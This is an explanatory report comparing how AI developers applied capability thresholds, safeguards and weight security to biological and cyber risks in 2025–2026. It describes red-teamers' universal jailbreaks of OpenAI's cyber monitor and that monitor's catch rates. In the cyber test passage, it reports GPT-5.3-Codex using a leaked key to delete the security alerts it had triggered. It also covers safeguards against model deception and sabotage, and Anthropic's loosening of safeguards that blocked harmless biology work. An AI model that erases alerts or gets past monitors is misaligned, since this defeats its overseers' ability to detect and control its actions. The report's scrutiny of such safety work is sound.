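A safeguard that survived retraining would give developers of open models something to activate as a precaution. OpenAI tried one candidate when it filtered hazardous biological material out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. On biology tests, gpt-oss still did about as well as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way. *Deep Ignorance* had reported much better results from filtering. OpenAI published few details of its filter, so it is hard to tell whether the method failed or OpenAI applied it too lightly.

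Researchers have continued to look for such a safeguard. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites OpenAI's worst-case study and work on "self-destructive" language models, which are meant to lose their abilities when someone retrains them for harmful purposes.

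## Google DeepMind and xAI in 2025: early warnings and similar scores

On 1 August 2025, four days before OpenAI published gpt-oss, Google DeepMind announced that it could not rule out that its new model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, had a dangerous level of capability related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. About three weeks earlier, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had launched Grok 4 without publishing any safety tests. Grok 4 later proved about as good at virology questions as the model that OpenAI treated as High.

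### Google's warning lines and security levels

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), in the February version that applied to Deep Think, defines "critical capability levels" at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the developer adds protections. They play the same role as Anthropic's and OpenAI's capability thresholds. Below each level, Google sets an alert threshold, a test result showing that a model might reach the critical level before the next round of tests. The gap between the two must cover the progress Google expects between rounds. If models improve faster than expected, Google can test more often or move the alert threshold.

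When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the critical level and draws up a response plan. The plan usually includes protections, and it can pause release or further development if adequate protections don't exist yet. The February version has no rule for cases where it is unclear whether a model has reached a critical level. Like OpenAI's framework, it allows precautionary activation but doesn't require it.

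A model reaches the relevant level, CBRN uplift 1, if it can "significantly assist a low-resourced actor with dual-use scientific protocols" and thereby substantially increase that person's ability to cause mass casualties. Google measures the increase against a person who uses no generative AI.

Google also recommends a level of weight security on RAND's scale for each critical level. For models that reach CBRN uplift 1, it recommends SL2, one step below the level meant to stop cybercrime syndicates and insiders. Google accepts that a leak of such a model "could be highly damaging" but reasons that low-resourced actors are unlikely to be able to steal one. It reserves SL3 and SL4 for models that can speed up or automate AI research.

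This reasoning assumes that the thief and the weapon-maker are the same person, but criminals could steal the weights and sell or publish them. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a post on Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch blog, argues for this reason that SL3 is appropriate for current models. Google noted, however, that its actual security may often exceed its recommendations.

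### Gemini 2.5 Deep Think

Deep Think follows several lines of reasoning at once when it works on a problem. Google ran its full set of tests for dangerous capabilities because the model differed so much from the earlier Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), Deep Think beat every earlier Gemini model on multiple-choice tests of virology, laboratory methods and hazardous knowledge. Specialists who graded its longer answers found them often more detailed and sometimes more accurate than those of earlier models, but the answers did not reliably take a person through all the hardest steps of an attack.

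The most influential evidence came from 15 experts, eight of them from Google, who questioned the model about specific attack scenarios. Google then asked them how much the model would raise an attacker's chance of success and how much time it would save. The experts disagreed about how likely an attack was to succeed without the model, but estimated that it gave substantial uplift over web searches in some stages. Google did not publish their estimates or the result that marks the alert threshold, and it withheld details of the attack scenarios to prevent misuse.

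Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4 had measured what participants wrote with the model's help, whereas Google relied on specialists' predictions of what an attacker would accomplish. Such predictions are hard to make. Outside testers found that Deep Think sometimes made mistakes only an expert would notice, so a novice who followed its instructions could fail.

Google concluded that Deep Think had reached the alert threshold for CBRN uplift 1, and that it needed more study to determine whether the model had also reached the critical level. Google wrote that it was taking a precautionary approach "since we cannot rule out" that possibility.

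Reaching an alert threshold does not always lead to this conclusion. Deep Think also reached the alert threshold for assistance with cyberattacks, but Google decided that the model was below the critical level. The conclusions probably differed because of the tests. Google had hacking challenges that resembled real attacks, and Deep Think failed most of the hard ones. Google had no equally realistic test for biological weapons.

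Google's response consisted of deployment safeguards:

- measures in the model and around it to prevent dangerous answers, together with limits on how much a person could use it
- automated review of usage after the fact, with human specialists checking whatever the system flagged
- the power to disable abusive accounts
- continued attempts by testers to find jailbreaks

An internal council reviewed the safety case for these measures before launch. Google did not publish that case or any figures on how well the safeguards worked, so outsiders had much less to assess than they did for Claude Opus 4 or ChatGPT agent.

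The card mentions weight security in one sentence, where Google wrote that its protections had "already been aligned with RAND SL2", the level its framework sets for CBRN uplift 1. The finding therefore gave Google no reason under its framework to strengthen its weight security. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* describes the SL2 claim as credible, though Google offered no evidence for it, and the level as too low.

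### Gemini 3 Pro and the redefined level

Google DeepMind published version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) on 22 September, seven weeks after Deep Think's launch. The new version redefines CBRN uplift 1 as uplift to "low to medium resourced actors" that results in "additional expected harm at severe scale". The old definition concerned how much more a person could do with the model. The new one also depends on how likely someone is to use that ability and how much damage would follow.

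As a hypothetical example, if a model raised the yearly chance of an attack that kills a million people by one in 10,000, the added expected harm would be 100 deaths a year. If only a tenth as many people attempted such an attack, the added expected harm would fall to 10 deaths a year, even though the model would be just as capable. Google has not published how much expected harm it counts as severe, and it describes its estimates as highly uncertain.

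Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), published in November, applies the new definition. Google found that Gemini 3 Pro had reached neither the critical level nor the alert threshold. It also reported that "subsequent analysis" had confirmed that Deep Think was below the critical level, a question it had left open in August. Google did not describe this analysis or say which definition it had used.

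Gemini 3 Pro did significantly better than Deep Think on a benchmark of biological research skills, with a notable gain in planning DNA cloning, and about the same on virology troubleshooting. But it stayed below a warning threshold that Deep Think had crossed. Google attributed this to the updated framework, which it called "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm".

Google also had evidence that supports its conclusion without a change of definition. Expert testers compared the model with what an attacker could find online and found that it mostly saved time. Outside testers thought it could help people with technical training work faster, but that it gave less trained people little help and sometimes hindered them. Google also considered preliminary results from a randomised trial run by Panoplia Laboratories, in which novices did physical laboratory work, some with language models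 (including Gemini 2.5 Pro) and some with only the internet. Google did not report the trial's numbers, but listed it among the evidence that showed no dangerous uplift.

Google's verdict may well be right, but Google changed the definition and gathered better evidence at the same time, so outsiders can't tell how much each contributed to the verdict. Reporting how Gemini 3 Pro measured against the old definition would have shown this.

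Google kept its deployment safeguards for CBRN as a precaution even though the model had not reached the warning line. It also stated a general rule that it had left out of both versions of the framework. If it cannot rule out that a model has reached a critical level, it designates the model as having reached that level and will "mitigate accordingly". This brings Google's position on uncertainty much closer to Anthropic's, at least for deployment.

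The report has a general paragraph on weight security that lists measures such as access management, physical security and threat detection. This time Google did not name a security level. Version 3.0 still recommends level 2 for CBRN uplift 1 but allows exceptions, for example when Google's protection matches what other developers apply to similar models.

### Grok 4

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, according to the *Grok 4* page in Microsoft's model catalogue. Eight days later, Fortune (2025) reported that xAI had published no safety testing for the model. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, xAI and other developers had promised to be transparent about their risk assessments. xAI may have tested Grok 4 before the launch, but nobody outside the company could examine any results.

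xAI also had no finished safety framework when it launched Grok 4. In February, xAI (2025) had released a draft for "future models not currently in development", which may have excluded Grok 4, and promised an update within three months. The final *Risk Management Framework* from xAI (2025) and the Grok 4 model card are both dated 20 August, six weeks after the launch and more than three months after the update was due.

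xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) calls biology "the area of highest concern" and reports that the model's abilities "significantly exceed human expert baselines".

| Test, with safeguards removed | Human experts | Grok 4 through the API | Grok 4 on the web |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols (BioLP-Bench) | 38.4% | 47% | 44% |
| Virology Capabilities Test, text only | 22.1% | 60% | 71% |

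The expert figure for virology comes from the full test, which includes images, so the comparison isn't exact, but the gap is too large for this to matter much. SecureBio measured Grok 4 at only 45.8% on the text-only questions, in results that OpenAI published with GPT-5, and the difference from xAI's figure is harder to explain. Refusals might explain part of it, since xAI had removed its safeguards, and so might different prompts or scoring. SecureBio's figure is better for comparing developers because SecureBio tested all the models itself. It puts Grok 4 level with gpt-5-thinking (46.0%) and o3 (44.8%).

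xAI did not ask whether these abilities crossed a threshold. It argued that a high score shows a greater capability to enable weapons development but "not necessarily increased risk", and it rated Grok 4's overall risk of malicious use as low. This is a legitimate distinction, because strong safeguards can make a capable model safe to offer. But one of xAI's reasons was the strength of existing controls against weapons proliferation, which is more convincing for nuclear weapons than for biological ones. As OpenAI's Boaz Barak had argued, biological materials are easier to obtain. In the same card, xAI also cited research to support the claim that frontier models "significantly lower the barrier to entry" for making bioweapons.

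The low rating therefore depends heavily on the safeguards. xAI used filters to block requests about biological and chemical weapons, and it added a policy on refusing harmful requests to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. It reported that Grok 4 answered almost none of several thousand harmful requests, and about 1% of them when a jailbreak was added to the system prompt. Those requests covered serious crime in general, so the rate for biological weapons could differ. In Microsoft's evaluations, Grok 4 scored lower on safety and jailbreak benchmarks than other models Microsoft offered in the same way. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* criticises xAI for not explaining what its filters were or how well they worked, and reports that Grok 4 did not refuse direct requests about making the nerve agent sarin.

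Safeguards of this kind also give unusually little protection after a theft, because a thief could run the model without the system prompt or the filters. xAI reported that adding the refusal policy to the system prompt "greatly reduces" harmful answers, so a stolen copy would presumably give more of them than the product does, even before any retraining.

xAI did not mention weight security in the model card. In the framework, it claimed protection sufficient to keep critical model information from being "stolen by a motivated non-state actor". Taken literally, this is a stronger claim than Anthropic's. It makes no exception for criminal groups with state-level resources, or for xAI's own employees, who are non-state actors too. xAI gave no supporting evidence, and *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* calls the claim "very implausible". A companion post, *xAI's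 new safety framework is dreadful*, concludes that the framework as a whole does very little to reduce risk.

### Similar scores, different duties

The developers mostly agreed about what to worry about but differed on what a worrying result obliged them to do. In May 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* described an emerging consensus on "non-expert uplift" as the threshold for biology.

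Although Grok 4, gpt-5-thinking and o3 had nearly identical virology scores, OpenAI treated gpt-5-thinking, but not o3, as High, and xAI called Grok 4 low risk. A single test cannot determine how a model should be classified, and none of these companies claimed to rely on it alone. But under Anthropic's policy, xAI would have had to show that Grok 4 was far enough below the threshold not to need the stricter standard. That would have been difficult, because xAI itself called the model's biology capabilities superhuman.

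The companies' duties differed most on weight security. Anthropic and Google DeepMind said in nearly the same words that they could not rule out a dangerous capability. Anthropic's policy then called for protection against organised criminals, while Google's called for SL2, which the company already had. The defences that a criminal group would have faced when seeking a model with dangerous biological knowledge therefore depended more on each company's framework than on how dangerous its model was.

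| Developer and model | Wording of the finding | Deployment safeguards | Stated weight security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 (May) | "Unable to rule out" the need for ASL-3 | Classifiers for biological weapons, monitoring, rewards for reporting jailbreaks | ASL-3, against criminals and corporate spies but not insiders with access to systems that process weights |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT agent (July) | No "definitive evidence", but treated as High | Refusal training, two-stage monitoring, bans | General list of controls; no statement that it met the High standard |
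| xAI, Grok 4 (July; card in August) | Biology above expert level; "low risk" overall | Refusal policy in the system prompt, filters | None in the card; the framework claims protection against non-state thieves |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (August) | Alert threshold reached; "cannot rule out" the critical level | Measures to block dangerous answers, monitoring, account enforcement | SL2, already in place |
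| OpenAI, gpt-oss-120b (August) | "Did not reach High capability" | Refusal training and filtered training data | None, because the weights are public |
| OpenAI, gpt-5-thinking (August) | No "definitive evidence", but treated as High | Two-stage monitoring, bans, labels for developers' end users | General list of controls; no statement that it met the High standard |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3 Pro (November) | Neither the alert threshold nor the critical level reached | CBRN safeguards kept as a precaution | General list of controls; no level named |

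## Later Claude models and the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy

When Anthropic activated the ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it described them as provisional. It said it would keep testing the model and "may remove or adjust" the protections if it concluded that Opus 4 had not passed the CBRN-3 threshold. Anthropic does not appear to have published a conclusion either way or to have removed the protections. Its log of policy changes up to May 2026 mentions neither a conclusion nor a removal.

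### How the provisional measure became permanent

Claude Opus 4.1 followed in August 2025. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) again describes ASL-3 as "a precautionary measure". The policy required a full round of tests only for a model "notably more capable" than the last fully tested model. Opus 4.1 was not, so Anthropic ran only automated tests, with no trials or red-teaming by people.

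Opus 4.1's results were as inconclusive as Opus 4's. It scored 86% and 67% on the two long virology tasks, again passing the rule-in threshold on only one. Another human trial might have helped, but Anthropic was now concentrating on showing that the model did not need ASL-4.

In September, Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 under ASL-3, although Sonnet 4 had stayed at ASL-2. It released Claude Opus 4.5 in November and said it had applied ASL-3 "based on the model's demonstrated capabilities". In explaining that release decision, Anthropic no longer mentioned precaution, but it also didn't claim that the model had crossed the CBRN-3 threshold.

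In February 2026, Anthropic explained why it had not settled whether the biological risk from its models was low or high. The models now passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests was not strong evidence that the risk was high. The company called this the "zone of ambiguity". It had supported an extensive laboratory trial, but those results were also ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had come out by the time the trial finished.

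Anthropic could have returned Opus 4 to ASL-2 only by ruling out dangerous capability, which its quick tests could no longer do. It also had little to gain from the change, because its newer models needed the same protections. A precaution is likely to last, whatever the company intended, if lifting it requires evidence the company has no practical way to get.

### Ruling out ASL-4

Once ASL-3 was in force, Anthropic had to show that each new model did not need ASL-4. For weapons, this meant ruling out CBRN-4, a threshold Anthropic described in the Opus 4.5 card as raising a second-tier state's biological weapons programme to the sophistication and success of a first-tier one.

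The rule-out was fairly easy for Opus 4.1. Like Opus 4, it scored below the rule-out threshold on four of six computational biology tasks. It averaged 0.48 on the creative biology questions, compared with 0.47 for Opus 4.

Anthropic found it harder to rule out CBRN-4 for Opus 4.5. On most biology tasks, the model did about as well as Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 or slightly better. But in an expert uplift trial, it helped participants substantially more than earlier models had. Participants scored higher and made fewer critical errors, though the remaining errors still made their protocols unworkable. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.5 had not crossed CBRN-4 but admitted that the rule-out was "less clear" than it would have liked. It expected that a clear rule-out might soon be "difficult or impossible".

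Better tests would solve only part of this problem. Anthropic said it had a limited understanding of state weapons programmes, partly because it could not get the relevant information. It therefore did not know which abilities such a programme lacks, or how much a model with a given test score would help one. For CBRN-3, the company could at least recruit people resembling the novices it was worried about.

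### The AI research threshold

Anthropic had a similar difficulty with AI R&D-4, the threshold for a model that can fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Opus 4.5's benchmark scores roughly reached the level above which Anthropic could no longer easily rule out that capability. The company then surveyed 18 employees who used the model heavily, and none thought it could replace such a researcher. Anthropic expected the model to struggle to stay coherent over several weeks and to work with colleagues.

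Later models exceeded the benchmarks by wider margins. The table combines the scores Anthropic reported for Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 with later scores from *Section 2*, an online summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, an April 2026 model. Anthropic may have changed the tasks between the two sets of scores, so small differences mean little.

| Test | Opus 4 | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
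|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-up of code that trains a language model (threshold in 2025: 4×) | 3.0× | 2.8× | 17× | 34× | 52× |
| Best speed-up on the "kernels" programming task | 73× | 58× | 252× | 190× | 399× |
| Average critical failures in virology protocols written with the model | – | – | 5.6 | 6.6 | 4.3 |

AI R&D-4 required ASL-3 security, which Opus 4.5 already had, and a written case that the model would not cause unacceptable harm by pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic decided to meet the second requirement by writing a "sabotage risk report" for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. This let it comply with its policy "without making difficult calls about edge cases". Anthropic was again applying a standard as a precaution, but this time the main added obligation was a report.

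In a February 2026 publication, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, but said that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

In his post *Claude Opus 4.6*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected that once Anthropic's models had outgrown its tests, the company proceeded "on the basis of vibes". He argued that if a model passes every test for an ability, the company should either presume that the model has the ability or admit that it needed better tests. In a second post, he agreed with releasing Opus 4.6 under ASL-3 but thought the process was "breaking down" and might not lead to the right decision for Opus 5.

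Anthropic can reply that these tests were designed only to rule an ability out, so passing them does not show that a model has it. But under the policy, the burden was on Anthropic to rule the ability out. Once the benchmarks could no longer support that conclusion, the decision depended heavily on the impressions of employees, who have an interest in their company's releases. The commitment to write reports made this less serious for the research threshold. Anthropic had no similar alternative for CBRN-4, because it had never clearly defined the ASL-4 protections that would be required if it could not rule the ability out.

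### What version 3.0 replaced

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026. It keeps capability thresholds, but less now depends on whether a model has crossed one. For each threshold, the policy lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do and, separately, what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic commits only to the first list.

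Two thresholds replace CBRN-3 and CBRN-4. Anthropic's system cards call them CB-1 and CB-2:

- CB-1 concerns non-novel weapons. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds "create/obtain and deploy" chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage.
- CB-2 concerns novel weapons. A model reaches it if it can significantly help threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams backed by experts, to cause damage far beyond that of past catastrophes such as COVID-19.

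CB-1 closely follows CBRN-3 but omits radiological and nuclear weapons. CB-2 differs more from CBRN-4, because it can apply to groups much smaller than a state programme but requires far greater harm. A model that helped a state produce a known agent more efficiently might have met CBRN-4's definition but not CB-2's. Anthropic revised CB-2 again in May 2026 to "better track the threat model of concern".

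Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months instead of deciding on a safety level for each model. In each report, it assesses the overall risk from its models with their protections in place and explains why it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. If it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must discuss how that model changes the analysis. Anthropic also sets public goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which it describes as "not hard commitments".

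### What happened to the security commitments

Anthropic promised to "maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections, including those for model weights. But version 3.0 of the policy omits the earlier list of attackers that the security standard must stop. It refers to "a number of noteworthy security controls" and allows the specifics to change as long as the measures stay at least as robust. Anthropic is therefore committed to maintaining a level of protection that outsiders never saw in detail. If its practice departs from what it described in a Risk Report, it must track and report noteworthy changes.

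| Capability | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0: Anthropic's own plan | Version 3.0: recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping novices make known weapons | ASL-3 security | Maintain or improve ASL-3 protections | A strong argument that theft won't make catastrophe significantly more likely; precautions against "opportunistic theft" |
| Helping state programmes (2.2) or making novel weapons (3.0) | ASL-4, never clearly defined | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more uses | Security roughly at RAND's SL4 |
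| Automating AI research | ASL-3 security and a case about misalignment at AI R&D-4 | Experimental security projects and central logs of AI development | Security roughly at SL4, plus protection against insiders with full access |

For known weapons, Anthropic asks less of the industry than of itself. Its recommendation for the industry refers to "opportunistic" theft, the term it had used for the attacks ASL-2 was meant to stop, whereas ASL-3 is aimed at organised criminals. The recommendation also calls for a strong argument about theft, which might in practice require more than the precautions it names.

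For novel weapons, Anthropic thinks SL4 is probably needed, but it commits only to security as strong as ASL-3. Even if it found that a model had crossed CB-2, the policy would not require it to protect the weights any better than before. In 2025, by contrast, being unable to rule out that a model had crossed the lower threshold was enough to require a stronger standard.

The research threshold also changed and now describes a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Mint's *Why is Anthropic delaying its next AI model until 2027?* reports that in November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic's AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as a year earlier, helped by the company's use of AI tools. The estimate doesn't establish that a model had crossed the threshold, because METR used a different comparison period and Anthropic had updated the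 definition by August.

### The dropped pledge to pause

Anthropic introduced its earlier policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safety and security measures. In version 2.2, this commitment included pausing training if Anthropic could not meet the required security standard, but version 3.0 contains no such general rule.

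Anthropic does promise to delay under two conditions, both limited to "highly capable" models, which are those that meet the research threshold. It will delay if it has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if all the competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments and it cannot yet match those arguments. Neither condition covers a model that is dangerous only because of its knowledge of biology. Version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate.

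Anthropic's main argument is that risk depends on the whole industry. If one developer paused while others went ahead with weaker protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the paused developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic also said that its uncertainty about biological risk had left it with a weak case for persuading others to act, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that it might be unable to meet the higher standards alone. It cited RAND's view that SL5 is "currently not possible".

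These reasons support abandoning a unilateral promise of SL5 better than they support abandoning a promise to pause for any weight-security failure. Anthropic says it can meet ASL-3 at reasonable cost, so it could have kept its rule to stop training if it fell below that standard. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of the research organisation GovAI, notes that it is now unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it failed to meet even its unilateral commitments.

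They also worried that dropping the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Announcing a pause would have been a credible warning to governments, and they doubted that a Risk Report describing high risk would provoke the same reaction. They feared that other companies might weaken their commitments without becoming more transparent in return, though they hoped that others would adopt Risk Reports too. They pointed out that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress, since outside review is mandatory only under narrow conditions.

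But the old pledge was weaker than many people believed. A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its protections if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund had already thought a pause was unlikely, and they concluded that it was better to be honest about constraints than to retain a promise that the company would not keep. They valued the Risk Reports, especially because they covered some models used only inside the company, and stressed that Anthropic had not lowered its existing protections.

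Their defence is persuasive about honesty, but less so about the years when Anthropic let people believe the pledge was firm. They acknowledge that some observers trust Anthropic's commitments less as a result.

### CB-1 reached, CB-2 not

Claude Mythos Preview, released to a limited group of users in April 2026, was the first model Anthropic assessed under version 3.0. According to *Section 2*, Anthropic found that the model had probably crossed CB-1, which is much closer to a rule-in than anything the company had said about Opus 4. The model could give specific, usable information that might save even experts substantial time. It scored 81% and 94% on long virology tasks, above the 80% threshold that Opus 4 had passed on only one of two tasks.

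Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed CB-2. More than a dozen experts questioned it and gave it a median rating of 2 out of 4 for uplift. They found it saved time but did not consistently produce new insights. It tended to favour complicated approaches over practical ones and had trouble telling which ideas would work. In a trial of catastrophic scenarios, reviewers judged no plan to be both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed.

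In the virology trial, average scores ranged from 27% in the control group to 68% with Mythos Preview working as an agent, but again nobody produced a complete protocol. The number of critical failures is hard to read as a measure of progress, because Opus 4.6 did worse on it than the older Opus 4.5.

The case that the model has not reached CB-2 therefore rests mostly on expert judgement about scientific creativity. That judgement is relevant to a threshold about novel weapons, but it will be hard to tell when it should change, because Anthropic had not defined a score at which the model would count as something worse than a "force multiplier", the experts' phrase for it.

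For several later models, Anthropic relied on comparisons with its existing models. It said in May that Claude Opus 4.8 did not advance capabilities beyond those of its most capable model, and in July that Claude Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, its strongest generally available model. It treated Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

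### The protections in late 2026

Anthropic now offers its most capable model in two forms, described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply to use Mythos. When Fable's classifiers block a biology request, the less capable Opus 5 answers instead.

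The company has adjusted these safeguards as it learned how often they blocked harmless work. In August it cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*), but it still barred work such as virology and toxicology. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports a further drop of about 40% between Fable 5.1 and 5.2. Anthropic says the newer safeguards are just as robust. It also built an automated system for finding jailbreaks. By October the system had met the goal of matching all its bug bounty participants combined, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*.

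None of this protects a stolen copy. Fable and Mythos are the same model, so the public product needs weight security as good as the restricted one's.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wrote that one purpose was to "improve the security guarding its model weights" (quoted in Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). He said that no incident had prompted the decision.

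Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had set up highly restricted computing clusters for training and running its most sensitive models. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and was replacing some outside software with its own. Anthropic had this many issues to fix even though it had been operating under ASL-3 for eighteen months. Outsiders don't know how serious the issues were, so they can't tell how many would have helped a thief reach the weights.

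Nine months after dropping its pledge to pause, Anthropic postponed training partly for weight security. It did so at its own discretion, without announcing that a model had crossed a threshold or naming the security level it had to reach before training could begin.

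## GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-6 Astra, 2026: the same trigger applied to cyberattack capability

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says that OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached the threshold but could not rule it out, the same reason the company had given for biology in 2025. Six months later, OpenAI could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the higher level, Critical. After 25 days, it announced that Astra had reached that level.

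### Why OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High

OpenAI rates a model High in cybersecurity if it removes the bottlenecks that limit how many attacks people can carry out. It could do this by automating either whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and use of software flaws that matter in real operations. In November 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected its models to cross this threshold "in the near future", but it rated its next coding model, GPT-5.2-Codex, below High.

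OpenAI had studied past cyberattacks that caused severe harm and found that each one required three skills. It chose one test for each skill and set a warning score, or "canary threshold", on each test.

| Skill | Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting flaws | Professional hacking puzzles | About the same | About the same |
| Working consistently | CVE-Bench, 34 tasks with real flaws in web applications | 87% | 90% |
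| Carrying out a whole attack | Cyber Range, 15 simulated networks | 53% | 80% |

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three warning scores. OpenAI regarded this as necessary for High capability but not sufficient, because the tests were easier than real attacks. The puzzles test isolated skills, CVE-Bench covers only web applications, and the simulated networks have no defenders to notice an intruder. OpenAI therefore could no longer rule out High capability, but the results did not establish it either. The procedure was clearer than the one for ChatGPT agent, for which OpenAI had not specified what scores would suggest High capability.

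The model improved most clearly on the simulated networks, where it passed 12 of the 15 scenarios, against 8 for its predecessor, although one success in 16 attempts counted as a pass. In one scenario, it worked out unaided that a server was running a modified program, found a copy, analysed it and used what it learned to take control. In another, it found a key that the testers had left in a log by mistake and used it to delete the security alerts it had set off.

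The evidence on consistency was weaker. OpenAI said GPT-5.2-Codex had missed High because it was not consistent enough, and it used CVE-Bench to test consistency. With three attempts at each of 34 tasks, the gap between 87% and 90% is about three attempts out of 102. If the attempts were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 4.5 points, so two equally consistent models would often differ by three points or more. The change from "below High" to "treated as High" may therefore have been partly due to chance.

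Outside tests made the model look less capable. In tests by the security company Irregular, GPT-5.3-Codex solved 86% of the network attack challenges, up from 68% for GPT-5.2-Codex. But GPT-5.2-Thinking, a general-purpose model that OpenAI had not treated as High, matched or beat the new model in all three of Irregular's categories, though Irregular ran it with different software. GPT-5.3-Codex also solved none of the challenges in a harder test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks. These results support OpenAI's decision not to claim that the model had reached High, though they don't show that it fell short.

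OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was less careful when he called GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026). This sounds like a claim that the model had the capability, not just that OpenAI couldn't rule it out.

### Safeguards that a thief would leave behind

People who defend computer systems need much of the same help as attackers, so OpenAI could not block all cybersecurity requests. It trained GPT-5.3-Codex to be as helpful as possible with most security work and to refuse clearly harmful actions, such as writing malware. A two-stage monitor, modelled on the one for biology, checked conversations for riskier requests. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Cyber Safety*, the company sent high-risk traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2. People who often needed the riskier help had to verify their identity through the Trusted Access for Cyber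 programme.

The monitor was fairly easy to defeat. On deliberately hard examples, it caught 88.8% of the answers it should have caught, and only about a quarter of its flags were correct. Red-teamers found 6 complete and 14 partial universal jailbreaks in 1,375 hours. The UK AI Security Institute developed another in about 10 hours. OpenAI decided that none of the red-teamers' jailbreaks should delay the launch, because the monitor was only one layer of protection and OpenAI could still find and ban abusive accounts.

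As with biology, the monitor, the rerouting and the identity checks would not apply to a stolen copy. OpenAI's short section on weight security largely repeats its 2025 text and still refers to the theft of "model weights used to power ChatGPT agent". Once again, the company neither stated that it met its High security standard nor listed theft among the remaining risks.

### The Midas Project's complaint

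Treating a model as High in biology had committed OpenAI to security controls and safeguards against misuse. For High capability in cybersecurity, its framework also requires safeguards against misalignment, meaning unintended behaviour by the model, such as deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work. OpenAI must have the misalignment safeguards in place for "large-scale internal deployment", because a model that is good at hacking might get around the company's internal controls on it.

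Five days after the launch, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported a complaint from the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies. The group claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards. If so, OpenAI might also have broken California's SB 53, which since January 2026 has required large AI developers to follow their own published safety frameworks.

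OpenAI replied that the safeguards are needed only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work towards a goal for a long time without human direction. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability. It conceded that the framework was "ambiguous" and pointed to a note in the system card explaining what it had meant. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote on X that the documents did not look ambiguous to him, and said OpenAI should have admitted the departure or changed its plan before the release.

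The critics' reading fits the text better. In OpenAI's framework, the words "in conjunction with" appear in the column that describes the risks of High cyber capability, but the column that lists the safeguards contains no such condition. The framework also proposes a report on misalignment safeguards for any model that combines long-range autonomy with High capability in any category. If the cyber requirement also applied only to autonomous models, it would add little to that provision. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary written when the framework came out, had already identified cybersecurity as the only category that triggers this type of safeguard.

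If the requirement did apply, OpenAI had not met it. The company monitored its staff's use of the model only after the fact, and it acknowledged in the system card that this monitoring would not be adequate for a formal report on internal safeguards.

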